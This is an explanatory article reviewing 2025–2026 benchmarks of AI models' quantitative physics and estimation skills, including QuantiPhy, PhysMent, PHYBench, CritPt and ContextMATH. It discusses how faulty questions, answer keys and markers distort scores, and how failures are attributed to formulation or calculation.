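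T5's results in 2021 were similar. Given all the relevant facts, it scored 0.36 when it wrote programs and 0.18 when it answered directly. When it had to supply the facts itself, the scores were 0.04 and 0.21. Breaking a problem down evidently helps when the model has the necessary facts, but can lower its score when it doesn't.

Stronger models that reason at length might choose better factors, and their errors might be less alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič switched extended reasoning off and tested no leading commercial models, so they didn't test this possibility. Averaging can also work well when a model's answers vary more. On a small set of questions about objects in containers, averaging cut gpt-oss-20b's error by 21.7%.

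### Measuring from video

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that accept video as well as text can estimate quantities from what they observe instead of relying on assumptions. Its 3,355 questions cover 569 short videos, some recorded and some computer-generated. Each question gives one fact, such as the size of an object, and asks for another size, a speed or an acceleration.

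In one test, the model is told that each billiard ball in a video is 57.4 mm wide and must estimate how fast the orange ball is moving after one second. Suppose a ball is 40 pixels wide in the image and the orange ball is moving at 300 pixels per second. Each pixel then represents 57.4 / 40 = 1.435 mm, so the orange ball's speed is 300 × 1.435 = 430.5 mm/s, or about 43 cm/s. The same scale works for any size, speed or acceleration at the same distance from the camera. For scenes with depth, the researchers also provide distance information.

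The score is the average of ten pass-or-fail marks with relative tolerances from 90% down to 5%. An answer that is 25% too high or too low passes seven of them and scores 70%. This rule penalizes overestimates more than REALFP's rule does. An answer half the true value scores 40%, while an answer twice the true value scores 0%.

GPT-5.1 had the highest average score of the 21 models, at 53.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.8%. People who answered questions about 18 of the videos scored 55.6%, but they had to judge by eye. A program that could locate the objects precisely in each frame should score far higher than both the models and the people. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may be a poor guide to models from late 2026.

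To test whether the models were actually measuring, Li and colleagues repeated 161 of the questions under other conditions. In one, they removed the video. In another, they kept the video but multiplied the given value by a factor between 0.001 and 700, which changed the right answer by the same factor. In a third, they led the model through the measurement in four steps, from pixels to real units. The table gives the scores in percent.

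| Model | Video and true fact | No video | Video and altered fact | Four guided steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 | 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 11.6 | 25.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly rely on what they already know about typical sizes and speeds. The scores without video are good evidence that models can get much of their score by guessing. Without the video, Grok's score fell by only about three points, and GPT-5 did much better. But GPT-5.1's score fell by 17 points and Gemini's by 15, so those two did get useful information from the video.

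The scores with altered facts are harder to interpret. A model that ignored the change and gave the original correct answer would score only about 1%. The models scored between 8% and 34%, so they must have used the altered fact at least some of the time. There may also have been good reason to doubt the altered facts. In one example on the project page, Li and colleagues gave the length of a car as 5,670 m, and GPT-5.1 calculated consistently from that figure. They describe this as a failure to notice an implausible scale, yet the test rewards answers calculated from the given figure. GPT-5.1 also often gave the acceleration of falling objects as roughly standard gravity, even when the video showed something else, which is clearer evidence of a model relying on its expectations over the video.

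The guided steps lowered the scores of 18 of the 21 models. As in a Fermi problem, the final answer combines several estimates, so an error in one, such as the number of pixels, carries through to the answer. GPT-5 was one of the exceptions and gained nearly 20 points, so its low score without the guided steps probably understates its ability.

### Measuring by experiment

A scientist can also intervene, for example by pushing a block to find out how much friction there is. *PhysMent* tests whether models can do this in 105 simulated scenes of moving, colliding and balancing objects. Models have 26 tools for applying forces, moving objects, advancing time and reading positions or speeds. In one scene, they must work out which of several spheres is hollow from how the spheres roll. Each model has a fixed limit of 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds, and running out counts as a wrong answer.

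The seven models got between 25% and 67% of the scenes right, depending on the model and the number of rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 29.5% with 5 rounds to 66.7% with 20, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 at about 40% as the rounds increased. Models did better when they had to compare objects than when they had to calculate a value. They did worst on scenes that involved only one physical concept but required a series of experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. GPT-5.5 scored 36.7% on these scenes, and the others scored 25% or less.

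In one such scene, the task was to find the coefficient of static friction between a block and a ramp by tilting the ramp until the block began to slide. DeepSeek R1 never tilted the ramp, but calculated an angle from the objects' starting positions, used it to get a coefficient of 0.24, and submitted that answer after two of its five rounds. The starting positions contain no information about friction, so the model failed to measure it.

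Several of the other published failures come from faults in the test. In one scene, a block with low friction should have slid further than a block with high friction, but the scene file contained the wrong friction values. Kimi K2.5 pushed both blocks and found that the high-friction block travelled 4.0 m and the other 0.1 m. It identified the contradiction, reported what it had measured and got no credit. In another scene, the task was to identify which of two ropes had the higher tension. GLM-5 named the correct rope, but the answer key gave the number of the weight hanging from it instead. In a third, the question gave a disk's mass as 2 kg, but the simulator reported 3.14 kg. GPT-5.5 used the simulator's value and was marked wrong.

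The marking program also rejected 150 answers, across 33 of the 105 scenes, that the researchers later judged correct, so the accuracy figures are only a rough guide to how well models can experiment. A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model measured anything. DeepSeek R1 answered slightly more scenes correctly than GLM-5, but only about half of the numerical statements in its reasoning could be traced to a reading from the simulator, compared with about three quarters of GLM-5's.

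## Physics problems with a known answer

Most physics tests require little estimation. They describe a situation, ask for a number or a formula, and compare the model's answer with one that a physicist has already worked out. A matching answer is good evidence that the model can somehow solve the problem, but it doesn't show whether the model derived the answer, remembered a similar solution or made two errors that cancelled. When an answer is marked wrong, the fault may lie in the question, the reference answer or the marking program. In 2026, physicists who checked six well-known tests found that such faults explained most of the supposed failures they examined.

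### Textbook and Olympiad problems

Strong models now solve most ordinary textbook problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 90% of end-of-chapter problems from Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*, a standard university textbook. It got 96% of the text-only problems right but only 79% of those that required combining text with a figure. Its accuracy also fell as the problems got harder. Solutions to this book have circulated for decades, so o4-mini had probably seen some of them in training.

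Scores on Olympiad problems look much worse. *PhysElite* contains 11,586 problems from the practice material of 15 secondary-school students who had won first prizes in physics. Three language models marked the final answers. The table shows the students and the top five of the 18 models.

| Solver | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Students | 48.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% |
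| o3-mini, without the diagrams | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.8% |

Oddly, o3-mini scored higher than GPT-5.2, although it is older and smaller and did not receive the diagrams. The researchers gave six of the models a written hint about the solution, which changed their scores by at most half a point. If the models had failed mostly because of the physics, hints should have helped more. Faulty reference answers would produce this pattern, but so would poor hints. The researchers extracted the problems from scanned pages with text-recognition software and corrected the text by hand, but with so many problems, some errors probably remain.

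The comparison with the students also requires caution. Their scores came from their usual training records, so they were used to problems of this kind. No model from late 2026 was tested.

### Partial credit for formulas

About two thirds of PhysElite's answers are formulas, which are awkward to mark because a correct formula can be written in more than one way. For example, the kettle's heating time can be written as mcΔT/P or as m × c × (T₂ − T₁)/P, where T₁ and T₂ are the starting and final temperatures. Relative tolerance doesn't help, because there is no number to compare.

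*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 500 physics problems, from high-school to Olympiad level, and every answer is a formula. Its marking program simplifies the model's formula and the reference formula, and gives the answer 100 points if the two are equal.

If they differ, the program can still award partial credit. It draws each formula as a tree in which every number, symbol and operation is a node. It then finds the smallest number of nodes that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one tree into the other. Dividing this number by the size of the reference tree gives the relative edit distance, r. The score is

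60 − 100r

or zero if r is 0.6 or more.

The kettle formula has seven nodes (four symbols, two multiplications and a division) if each operation takes two inputs. Replacing one node gives r = 1/7, or about 0.14, and a score of 60 − 14 = 46. The table applies the rule to some wrong answers.

| Answer | Edits | Score | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcΔT/P | 0 | 100 | nothing |
| mcT₂/P | 1 | 46 | uses the final temperature instead of the rise |
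| (mc + ΔT)/P | 1 | 46 | adds quantities of different dimensions |
| mcΔT/(2P) | 2 | 31 | half the correct time |
| mΔT/P | 2 | 31 | leaves out the heat capacity |

The exact scores depend on how the software draws the tree, but the scoring has the same weakness regardless. An answer that adds a temperature to something that isn't a temperature scores higher than one that is only off by a factor of two. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their program treats all nodes alike and ignores dimensions, and suggest adding a dimension check.

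Partial credit is more useful for comparing models than for judging a single answer. It ranked the models almost exactly as right-or-wrong marking did, but with less statistical noise. The researchers estimate that 500 problems marked with partial credit are as informative as about 1,500 marked right or wrong. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 36.9% of the formulas completely right, compared with 61.9% for physics students at Peking University.

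The program can also fail to recognise a correct formula. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth resting on top, where each ball has weight P. The reference answer is √6 P/18, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). Both equal about 0.136P, but the program gave the model zero. It gives zero whenever it cannot convert an answer into a form it can process, which may be what happened here.

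### Physicists check the wrong answers

That example comes from a large audit at Yale, in which physicists reviewed problems from six benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, they examined 250 questions on which the original marking had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. They attributed 143 rejections to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to a marker that had rejected a correct answer, and only 12 to real mistakes by the model.

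Some of the faults were obvious. One question asked for an electron's time of flight and offered three options, but gave neither a distance nor a speed. Another asked for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars, and the reference answer was −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither part of the fraction can be negative. The correct value, which GPT-5.6 Sol had given, is 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

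Ansari and colleagues then removed or repaired the faulty questions, switched to a common marking procedure that uses a language model, and tested the models again. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, averaged over several attempts. Multiplying each score by the number of questions gives the average number of correct answers per attempt.

| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
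|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 83.0% | 92.1% | 83.0 of 100 | 75.5 of 82 |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 26.5 of 100 | 78.5 of 87 |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced) | 13.0% | 94.6% | 13.0 of 100 | 70.0 of 74 |
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% | 95.5 of 202 | 91.3 of 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30.5 of 50 | 42.8 of 49 |
| CritPt (research problems) | 32.3% | 87.5% | 22.6 of 70 | 47.3 of 54 |

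On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the number of accepted answers rose greatly even though there were fewer questions, because the original marking programs had been rejecting many correct formulas. On CMT-Benchmark, the marking procedure stayed the same and the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions, so the improvement came mostly from the repairs.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, the model's score rose even though it gave slightly fewer correct answers than before. This happened because the physicists had removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in an earlier run. The validity of the higher score therefore depends on their judgment that those questions were faulty.

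Two of the reviewers checked 196 of the 250 questions and initially disagreed on 56. Most of these disagreements were about whether the question or the marker was at fault, and only 22 involved a possible mistake by the model. Even if all 22 had been ruled the model's mistakes, the model would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases.

A more serious limit is that the physicists reviewed only rejected answers on these four benchmarks. The audit would therefore have missed wrong answers that were marked correct, for example because they repeated a mistake in the reference solution, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Still, the audit is a good reason to distrust very low scores on unaudited tests. For PhysElite, experts marked 800 responses to check the AI markers, but there seems to be no comparable audit of its problems and reference answers.

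### Research problems in CritPt

CritPt ("Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test") was meant to be much harder than any Olympiad. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 challenges, each resembling a project for someone new to the field, and divided them into about 190 smaller tasks. They based the challenges on their own unpublished research, so models could not have memorised the solutions. The answers are hard to guess because they take forms such as lists of numbers, formulas or working Python functions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, experts spent more than 40 hours on average reviewing each challenge.

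When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best model solved almost none of the challenges. The table shows how scores have changed since then, on the original challenges and on corrected versions.

| Model | Version and conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original, no tools | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | original, with coding tools | about 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | original | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | original, no tools | 17.7% |
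| GPT-5.6 Sol | original, no tools | 32.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | original, no tools | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54 challenges checked at Yale, no tools | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54 challenges checked at Yale, with tools | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's corrected version | 88.4% |

The Gemini 3 Pro Preview score reported by The Decoder came from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The company's results page, *CritPt Benchmark*, now lists Claude Fable 5.2 first among models on the original challenges. Raising the reasoning setting further did not improve the score, which was 35.4%.

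The best model scored 35.7% on entry-level research problems. The much higher scores on corrected versions suggest that this figure understates what the model can do, but several things changed at once, and how much it understates depends on which of them raised the scores.

The selection of challenges can't explain much of the difference. Ansari and colleagues covered only 56 of the 70 challenges that Artificial Analysis uses, because they lacked experts for the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.6% of those 56 before anyone repaired a question. Even if it had failed the other 14, its score on all 70 would have been 66%, about twice the original figure.

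The repairs account for only a small part of the increase, from 82.6% to 87.5%, although the physicists found faults in 21 of the 56 challenges. One faulty challenge was to calculate the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins whose coupling strength is 1. The question didn't specify whether this number multiplies Pauli matrices, written σ, or spin operators, which are σ/2. This is much like leaving out a unit, because each term contains a product of two of them and the two conventions therefore give energies that differ by a factor of four.

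Tools probably helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which could use them in the Yale test but not in the original one. But tools can't fully explain the higher scores, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's score tripled even though it used none in either test.

The remaining possible explanations are the reference answers and the marking. The official solutions are secret, so the Yale physicists had to work out their own. The official solutions may contain errors, or the official marking program may reject correct answers, as PHYBench's did. Some of the physicists' solutions may also be wrong in the same way as the model's answers. Only one physicist reviewed each challenge, and reviewers could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves.

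Two other results support the higher scores. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. CritPt's makers have also released a revised version, CritPt v2. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 challenges in all five attempts, so each scored at least about 43%, higher than any model's score on the original version. However, the models could run code, which may explain part of the improvement.

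The corrected challenges still separate strong models from weaker ones. Kimi K3 scored 66.7% on the Yale set, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model without tools, scored 28.2%. The best models have mostly mastered problems of this kind, but these problems are easier than research, partly because someone has already established that a definite answer exists. Ansari and colleagues also gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents didn't fully solve any, although similar systems had solved open problems in mathematics.

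### Separate marks for the number, the unit and the method

*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) has 420 problems from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flight, of the kind engineers solve by hand when designing a vehicle's heat shield. It scores the number, the unit and the method separately, because an unsound method that gives a correct number once may fail badly in the next calculation.

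The mark for the number depends on its relative error. The table applies the rule to the kettle, whose correct time is 251 seconds.

| Relative error | Mark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 1.0 | 252 s |
| 1% to 10% | 0.7 | 240 s |
| 10% to 50% | 0.3 | 314 s |
| 50% or more | 0 | 1,171 s |

The benchmark calls the 10% to 50% band "order-correct", but this is much stricter than being within an order of magnitude, since an answer twice the true value gets no credit.

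The program marks the unit separately from the number, as right or wrong, and treats equivalent names such as pascals and newtons per square metre as the same. An answer of 251 minutes would get full marks for the number and fail on the unit, whereas it would score zero under the rules of the wireless engineering test by Tong and colleagues. Separate marks are better for finding out what a model can do, because they show whether the arithmetic was right, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone could safely use the answer.

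For the method, a language model acting as the marker scores eight aspects of the written solution from 0 to 2. The method score is

S = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈)/2

where each s is a score and each w is its weight. Choosing the right equation has the largest weight, 0.20. Reading the given values correctly, keeping units consistent and calculating accurately count for 0.15 each, and physical plausibility counts for 0.10. The rest goes to stating assumptions, interpreting the result and presenting it clearly.

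A serious error loses rather few points under these weights. A solution to the kettle problem that leaves the power as 2 and gets 251,160 seconds would still score 75 out of 100 if the marker gave zero for units and plausibility but found nothing else wrong. A solution with the wrong equation could score 80 if the rest were correct. A single error of this kind can ruin a heat shield, so a high average is not much reassurance. The average method scores of the 13 models ranged from 12.6 to 87.9.

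An expert also marked 62 of the solutions. The AI marker ranked the six models in this sample in almost the same order as the expert did. It agreed with the expert least often on physical plausibility, where it was too lenient on average, so it might accept an answer like 251,160 seconds.

### Reasoning or recall

Grading the written solution still doesn't show whether the model worked out the method or remembered it, because a remembered solution can look just as good as a new one. Testers can get better evidence by changing the problem.

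The simplest change is to use different numbers. A model that has memorised the answer of 251 seconds will fail if the kettle holds 1.7 litres, while one that applies the formula will get 285 seconds. A lower score on the altered problems suggests memorised answers, if the new arithmetic is no harder. A score that doesn't fall is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a memorised formula gives the right answer for both kettles.

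Some new numbers also change the physics, so a solver has to check whether the old formula still applies. Suppose the kettle contains 1.5 kg of ice at −10 °C instead of water at 20 °C. Putting a temperature rise of 110 degrees into the old formula gives about 345 seconds. But melting ice takes a lot of energy without raising its temperature, so the correct time is about 580 seconds.

A more drastic change is to alter a law of nature. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the time a planet takes to circle its star grows as the distance to the power of 1.5. At four times the distance, a year is eight times as long. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, the time would grow as the square of the distance, and the year would be 16 times as long. A model that answers eight may have recalled the familiar rule instead of deriving the new one, but it may also have overlooked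 the altered law or assumed it was a misprint, so the question has to make the change very clear.

Recall is a legitimate part of solving physics problems. Nobody can deduce the heat capacity of water from the wording of the kettle problem, and engineers have good reason to rely on remembered formulas. Many of the formulas in TPS-CalcBench come from measurements or long derivations, and choosing the right one is part of an engineer's skill, so a test of professional calculation should reward this knowledge. Recall is a problem when a test is supposed to measure derivation, or when a model uses a remembered result without checking that it applies.

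GPT-5.6 Sol still made mistakes of this last kind on the corrected benchmarks. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight, and in all four attempts the model assumed that the fragments' landing positions gave the position of the centre of mass. This would be valid if the fragments landed simultaneously, but they can land at different times. In another problem, the model wrongly included a minus sign in three of its four attempts. It took the sign from a published paper that correctly calculates a related but different quantity.

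Not all of the model's remaining failures involved recall. One question required the model to add three numbers, which it correctly calculated as 48, 16 and 128. Their sum is 192, but in every attempt the model added their reciprocals and got about 0.09.

Qiu and colleagues tried to measure how carefully models check what they are given. They supplied the beginning of a solution, inserted a mistake and let the model continue. One mistake made the dimensions inconsistent, one reversed a sign and another left out a height. The table shows the percentage of times the models still reached the right answer.

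| Model | Solving alone | Correct beginning | Wrong dimensions | Wrong sign | Missing height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 100 | 93 | 95 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 98 | 98 | 88 | 85 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 98 | 64 | 39 | 37 |
| o1-preview | 94 | 81 | 9 | 15 | 10 |

All four models could solve the problem on their own, but o1-preview rarely recovered from these mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 did best with the dimensional mistake. Qiu and colleagues found that it often checked dimensions or tried extreme cases. Those checks don't help when a mistake leaves the dimensions correct and gives sensible results in extreme cases. They call such checks "pseudo-genuine" reasoning because the model can make them without understanding the situation. That seems harsh, since physicists check their own work the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, both from 2025, usually recovered from all three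 mistakes, though less often when the height was missing.

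## Turning a described situation into equations

A wrong answer to a physics problem can come from the formulation (choosing the equation and filling in its values) or from the calculation. The distinction matters because a calculator can take over only the calculation. Several research groups have tried to find out which causes more failures. One attributes about 80% of failures to formulation, while another attributes two thirds to calculation and rounding. Much of the disagreement comes from how they counted failures.

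### Competition problems retold as stories

One way to isolate formulation is to keep the mathematics of a problem and change only its description. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Abstract to Contextual*, using two years of problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition, and the harder part of MATH-500, another set of competition problems. Their benchmark, ContextMATH, presents each problem as a story. A language model drafted the stories and three experts checked them.

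One AIME problem asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 3⁶ (729) have cubes that add up to a multiple of 3⁷ (2,187). The answer is the remainder when this count is divided by 1,000. The researchers rewrote it in two ways:

- *Plain retelling.* The three numbers become the outputs of components in an energy system. The story still states that they can't exceed 729 and that their cubes must add up to a multiple of 2,187.
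- *Hidden conditions.* The numbers become the steps flown by three drones. The steps must stay below some power of 3, and the story reveals only that 250 steps are allowed and 2,000 are not, which leaves 729. The cubes must add up to a multiple of another power of 3. A total of 1,458 (2 × 3⁶) fails and 8,748 (4 × 3⁷) succeeds, so this power must be 3⁷.

The drone story mistakenly says "below" 729, which excludes 729 itself, while the original problem allows it. Taken literally, the story has 873,422 solutions instead of 885,735, so the answer is 422, not the official 735. A model that read the story carefully would presumably be marked wrong.

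Cao and colleagues tested 46 open models and 15 commercial ones. Both groups lost an average of 13 percentage points on the plain retellings. On the stories with hidden conditions, the open models lost 34 points and the commercial ones 20. The table shows how many of the 60 AIME problems some of the strongest models solved.

| Model | Original | Plain retelling | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
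| GPT-5 | 54 | 49 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54 | 43 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 39 | 38 |
| o3 | 48 | 42 | 38 |

These models attempted each problem only once, so small differences may be due to chance. But the overall drop isn't due to one unusually hard set of stories. When the researchers wrote two more sets for the 2024 problems, GPT-5 averaged 82.2% across all three, close to its 83.3% on the first.

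The plain retellings are the better test of formulation, because hidden conditions require extra calculation as well as careful reading, and a model can fail at either. Even the plain retellings may partly measure recall, because the original problems are public and a model that remembers a solution may not recognise the same problem in a story about energy systems.

The stories also contain no real physics. The "energy score" in the drone story is just the sum of the cubes, and the solver never has to choose a physical law or supply a missing constant. ContextMATH therefore tests only part of what the kettle problem requires. The models tested on it date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

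### Counting the same failures in two ways

Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the errors that DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B made on the retold AIME problems. It attributed about 80% of them to formulation.

In one of these failures, DeepSeek-R1 missed the condition that a gear must take at least 10 seconds to complete a rotation. The story gave this condition as a rotation time that must not exceed six rotations per minute. Six rotations per minute is one every 10 seconds. The wording made the mistake more likely because it compares a time with a rate.

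The 80% figure covers only problems that the same model had solved in their original form. This restriction makes sense for explaining why stories lower the scores, but it favours formulation as the explanation, because a model that solved the original can evidently do the mathematics and is more likely to fail on the story by misreading it.

In a second experiment without this restriction, the researchers asked models to extract the mathematical problem from each story without solving it. Another model then checked whether the result was equivalent to the original problem. GPT-5 formulated 81.4% of the problems correctly, and Qwen3-32B formulated 75.0% correctly. GPT-5's accuracy ranged from 90.5% on MATH-500 to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME.

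Cao and colleagues also report how often correct formulations and correct answers went together. For Qwen3-32B, 64.9% of correct formulations came with a correct answer, and 81.9% of correct answers came with a correct formulation. These rates imply roughly the following results for every 100 retold problems.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right formulation | 49 | 26 |
| Wrong formulation | 11 | 14 |

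By this count, Qwen3-32B had formulated the problem correctly in 26 of its 40 failures, or about two thirds, and GPT-5 had done so in a similar share. The two results are compatible because the second includes problems that were too hard for the model in any form. They show that the choice of cases can easily reverse the conclusion about what causes most failures.

The table also casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that a model needs a correct formulation to reach a correct answer, since 11 of the 60 right answers came with a wrong formulation. However, the models wrote their formulations and solutions in separate attempts, so a model may have misread a story in one attempt and understood it in the other.

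### Wrong concepts and familiar formulas

Research problems in physics require specialised knowledge as well as careful reading. *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 recent theoretical papers from *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks. Each task gives a goal but not the method. Models could run code but not search the web, and they earned points for intermediate results as well as final answers. The best of six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44 out of 100.

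For most of the models, about 45% to 55% of errors came from choosing an inappropriate theory or formula. Another 20% to 30% or so were calculation errors, even though the models had code to help them, and about 8% to 13% were faulty derivations. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with 64% of its errors classed as incomplete or unsupported answers. It often restarted its derivations and added unjustified assumptions to keep them consistent.

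A model that uses a wrong formula in PRL-Bench may have understood the task but not known the specialised theory it required. A reference book might fix that, but it would not help a model that misread a story in ContextMATH.

Detailed knowledge of the theory can also lead very strong models to make mistakes. In October 2026, *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* reported tests of 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. Twelve models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 choose one decisive cause for each failure. The table shows each cause as a percentage of each group's failures.

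| Decisive cause | Stronger half of models | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics or method | 23.4 | 47.2 |
| Calculation | 21.6 | 18.6 |
| A familiar result replaced the one required | 23.4 | 13.4 |
| Answer missing or not as requested | 31.5 | 20.8 |

In one problem, Kimi K3 had to find a conserved charge with a normalisation fixed by the question. It derived the correct formula, Q/e + θeg/(8π²), where e is the strength of the interaction. It then multiplied the formula by e to turn the first term into the electric charge in its usual form, and gave the result as its answer. Other models used a textbook's sign or definition instead of the one in the question.

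Such mistakes resemble GPT-5.6 Sol's error with the minus sign it took from a published paper. They are a danger in engineering, where a project may have good reasons to define a quantity in an unusual way. But they are rare in this test. The stronger half of the models together failed fewer than 100 times, and a familiar result was the decisive cause of about a quarter of those failures.

### Good plans and missing code

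Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) came to a very different conclusion in *How Far Are We?*, which used 97 problems from a Chinese modelling competition for postgraduate students. One problem is to track moving targets using readings from several radar stations. The problems have no single right answer, so contestants submit a report that describes their assumptions, model, code and results.

Liu and colleagues divided the work into seven stages and had a language model mark each stage out of 10 against criteria written for that problem. Models did well at identifying and formulating the problem. They got about 4 to 6 points for making assumptions and for building and solving the mathematical model, and mostly 2 to 3 for writing code and checking the results. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones in the first two stages but hardly any better in the later ones. Liu and colleagues conclude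 that models understand problems much better than they carry out the work.

The marks agreed fairly well with those of medal-winning students, reaching 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An older, more general marking scheme reached only 0.01, because it rewarded reports for looking professional. It gave 8.5 to 9 points to a report on the radar problem whose code didn't run.

However, the experiment made formulation easier than it would be in a real contest, because the researchers gave every model the same expert-checked list of subtasks, which already organised much of the problem. Liu and colleagues also define formulation narrowly in their seven stages. In a broader sense, a formulation mistake is any mistake that turns a situation into the wrong equations or conditions, such as assuming that all radar errors are independent or leaving out a variable. Liu and colleagues count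 such mistakes under assumptions and model construction, where the marks were mediocre.

The low marks for code don't necessarily mean the models calculate badly, either. Depending on the model, 58% to 89% of the reports that scored below 8 for code contained no usable code. The models often described a calculation without doing it. The strongest models tested were DeepSeek-V3.2 and o4-mini. Today's coding agents run their programs and fix errors as they go, so they should do much better at this stage.

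### Everyday calculations in ORCA

Another test attributed most errors to arithmetic. *The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, tested five chatbots in October 2025 on 500 everyday questions in subjects such as finance, health and physics. Accuracy ranged from 45.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 63.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers classed 34.7% of the errors as rounding or precision, 33.4% as calculation, 13.4% as a wrong formula or method and 11.8% as a wrong assumption.

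Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, a company whose online calculators supplied the reference answers. They recommend that language models pass their arithmetic to dedicated calculation software. This may be good advice, but the company has an interest in it. The marking was also unusually strict, since an answer counted as correct only if it matched the calculator's display to the last digit. Accepting the answers classed as rounding errors would raise the average score from about 54% to about 70%.

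The published examples show how much depends on the company's own assumptions.

| Question | Company's answer | Chatbot's answer | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index at 180 lb and 5 ft 3 in | 31.9 | 31.8 | rounding |
| Adult weight of a 3 kg puppy aged six weeks | 57.32 lb | 26.32 lb | wrong assumption |
| Power lost in a resistor connected to seven LEDs, with a current of 5 mA | 42 mW | 294 mW | wrong input value |
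| Savings after 32 years, from $40,000 plus $500 a month at 7% | $1,009,919.76 | $1,056,211.38 | slip in compound interest |

The puppy question doesn't give the breed. The company's rule divides the puppy's weight by its age in weeks and multiplies by 52, as though every dog grew at a constant rate for a year. In the LED question, Claude applied the 5 mA to each LED instead of the whole circuit, which made its answer seven times too large.

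In the savings question, Grok's total differed from the company's almost entirely because the two formulated the problem differently, not because of the arithmetic slip the researchers describe. They point out that Grok calculated the growth of the initial $40,000 as $348,659 instead of $348,611, but this accounts for only $48 of a difference of about $46,000. Grok's total matches, to within a cent, what the saver would have if each year's $6,000 went into the account at the start of the year. The company's total assumes deposits at the end of the year. The question says that the saver pays in every month, so neither assumption quite fits.

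### Why the breakdowns disagree

The savings question shows that sorting errors requires judgment, and researchers often leave this judgment to another language model. In one problem from the field theory study, GPT-5.6 Luna had to count the lines in a diagram of particle interactions and counted each internal line once instead of twice. In another, GPT-5.6 Terra got a mass wrong because it overlooked how the question had scaled a field. The researchers class the first mistake as conceptual and the second as a calculation error, but one could easily argue the reverse. Three experts checked the AI marker's judgments of whether answers were correct and agreed with 98% of them, but the researchers report no such check of the error categories.

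The totals also depend on how errors are counted when a solution contains several. *MatSciBench*, a set of 1,340 textbook problems in materials science by Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026), counts only the first error in a solution. If someone solving the kettle problem leaves the power as 2 and then multiplies incorrectly, this rule would record only the formulation error. Since formulation normally comes before calculation, the rule tends to make calculation errors look rarer than they are.

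In the field theory study, Claude Opus 5 had to assign each failure to the first category that fitted, checking for an answer in the wrong form, then familiar results, then calculation. A failure counted as conceptual only if none of these fitted. A different order could have produced a noticeably different table from the same solutions.

Using code removes some calculation errors, so formulation errors make up a larger share of the remaining failures even if the model formulates problems just as well as before. PRL-Bench allowed models to use code. ORCA tested chatbots through their ordinary websites and apps, where the company running each chatbot decides which tools it can use.

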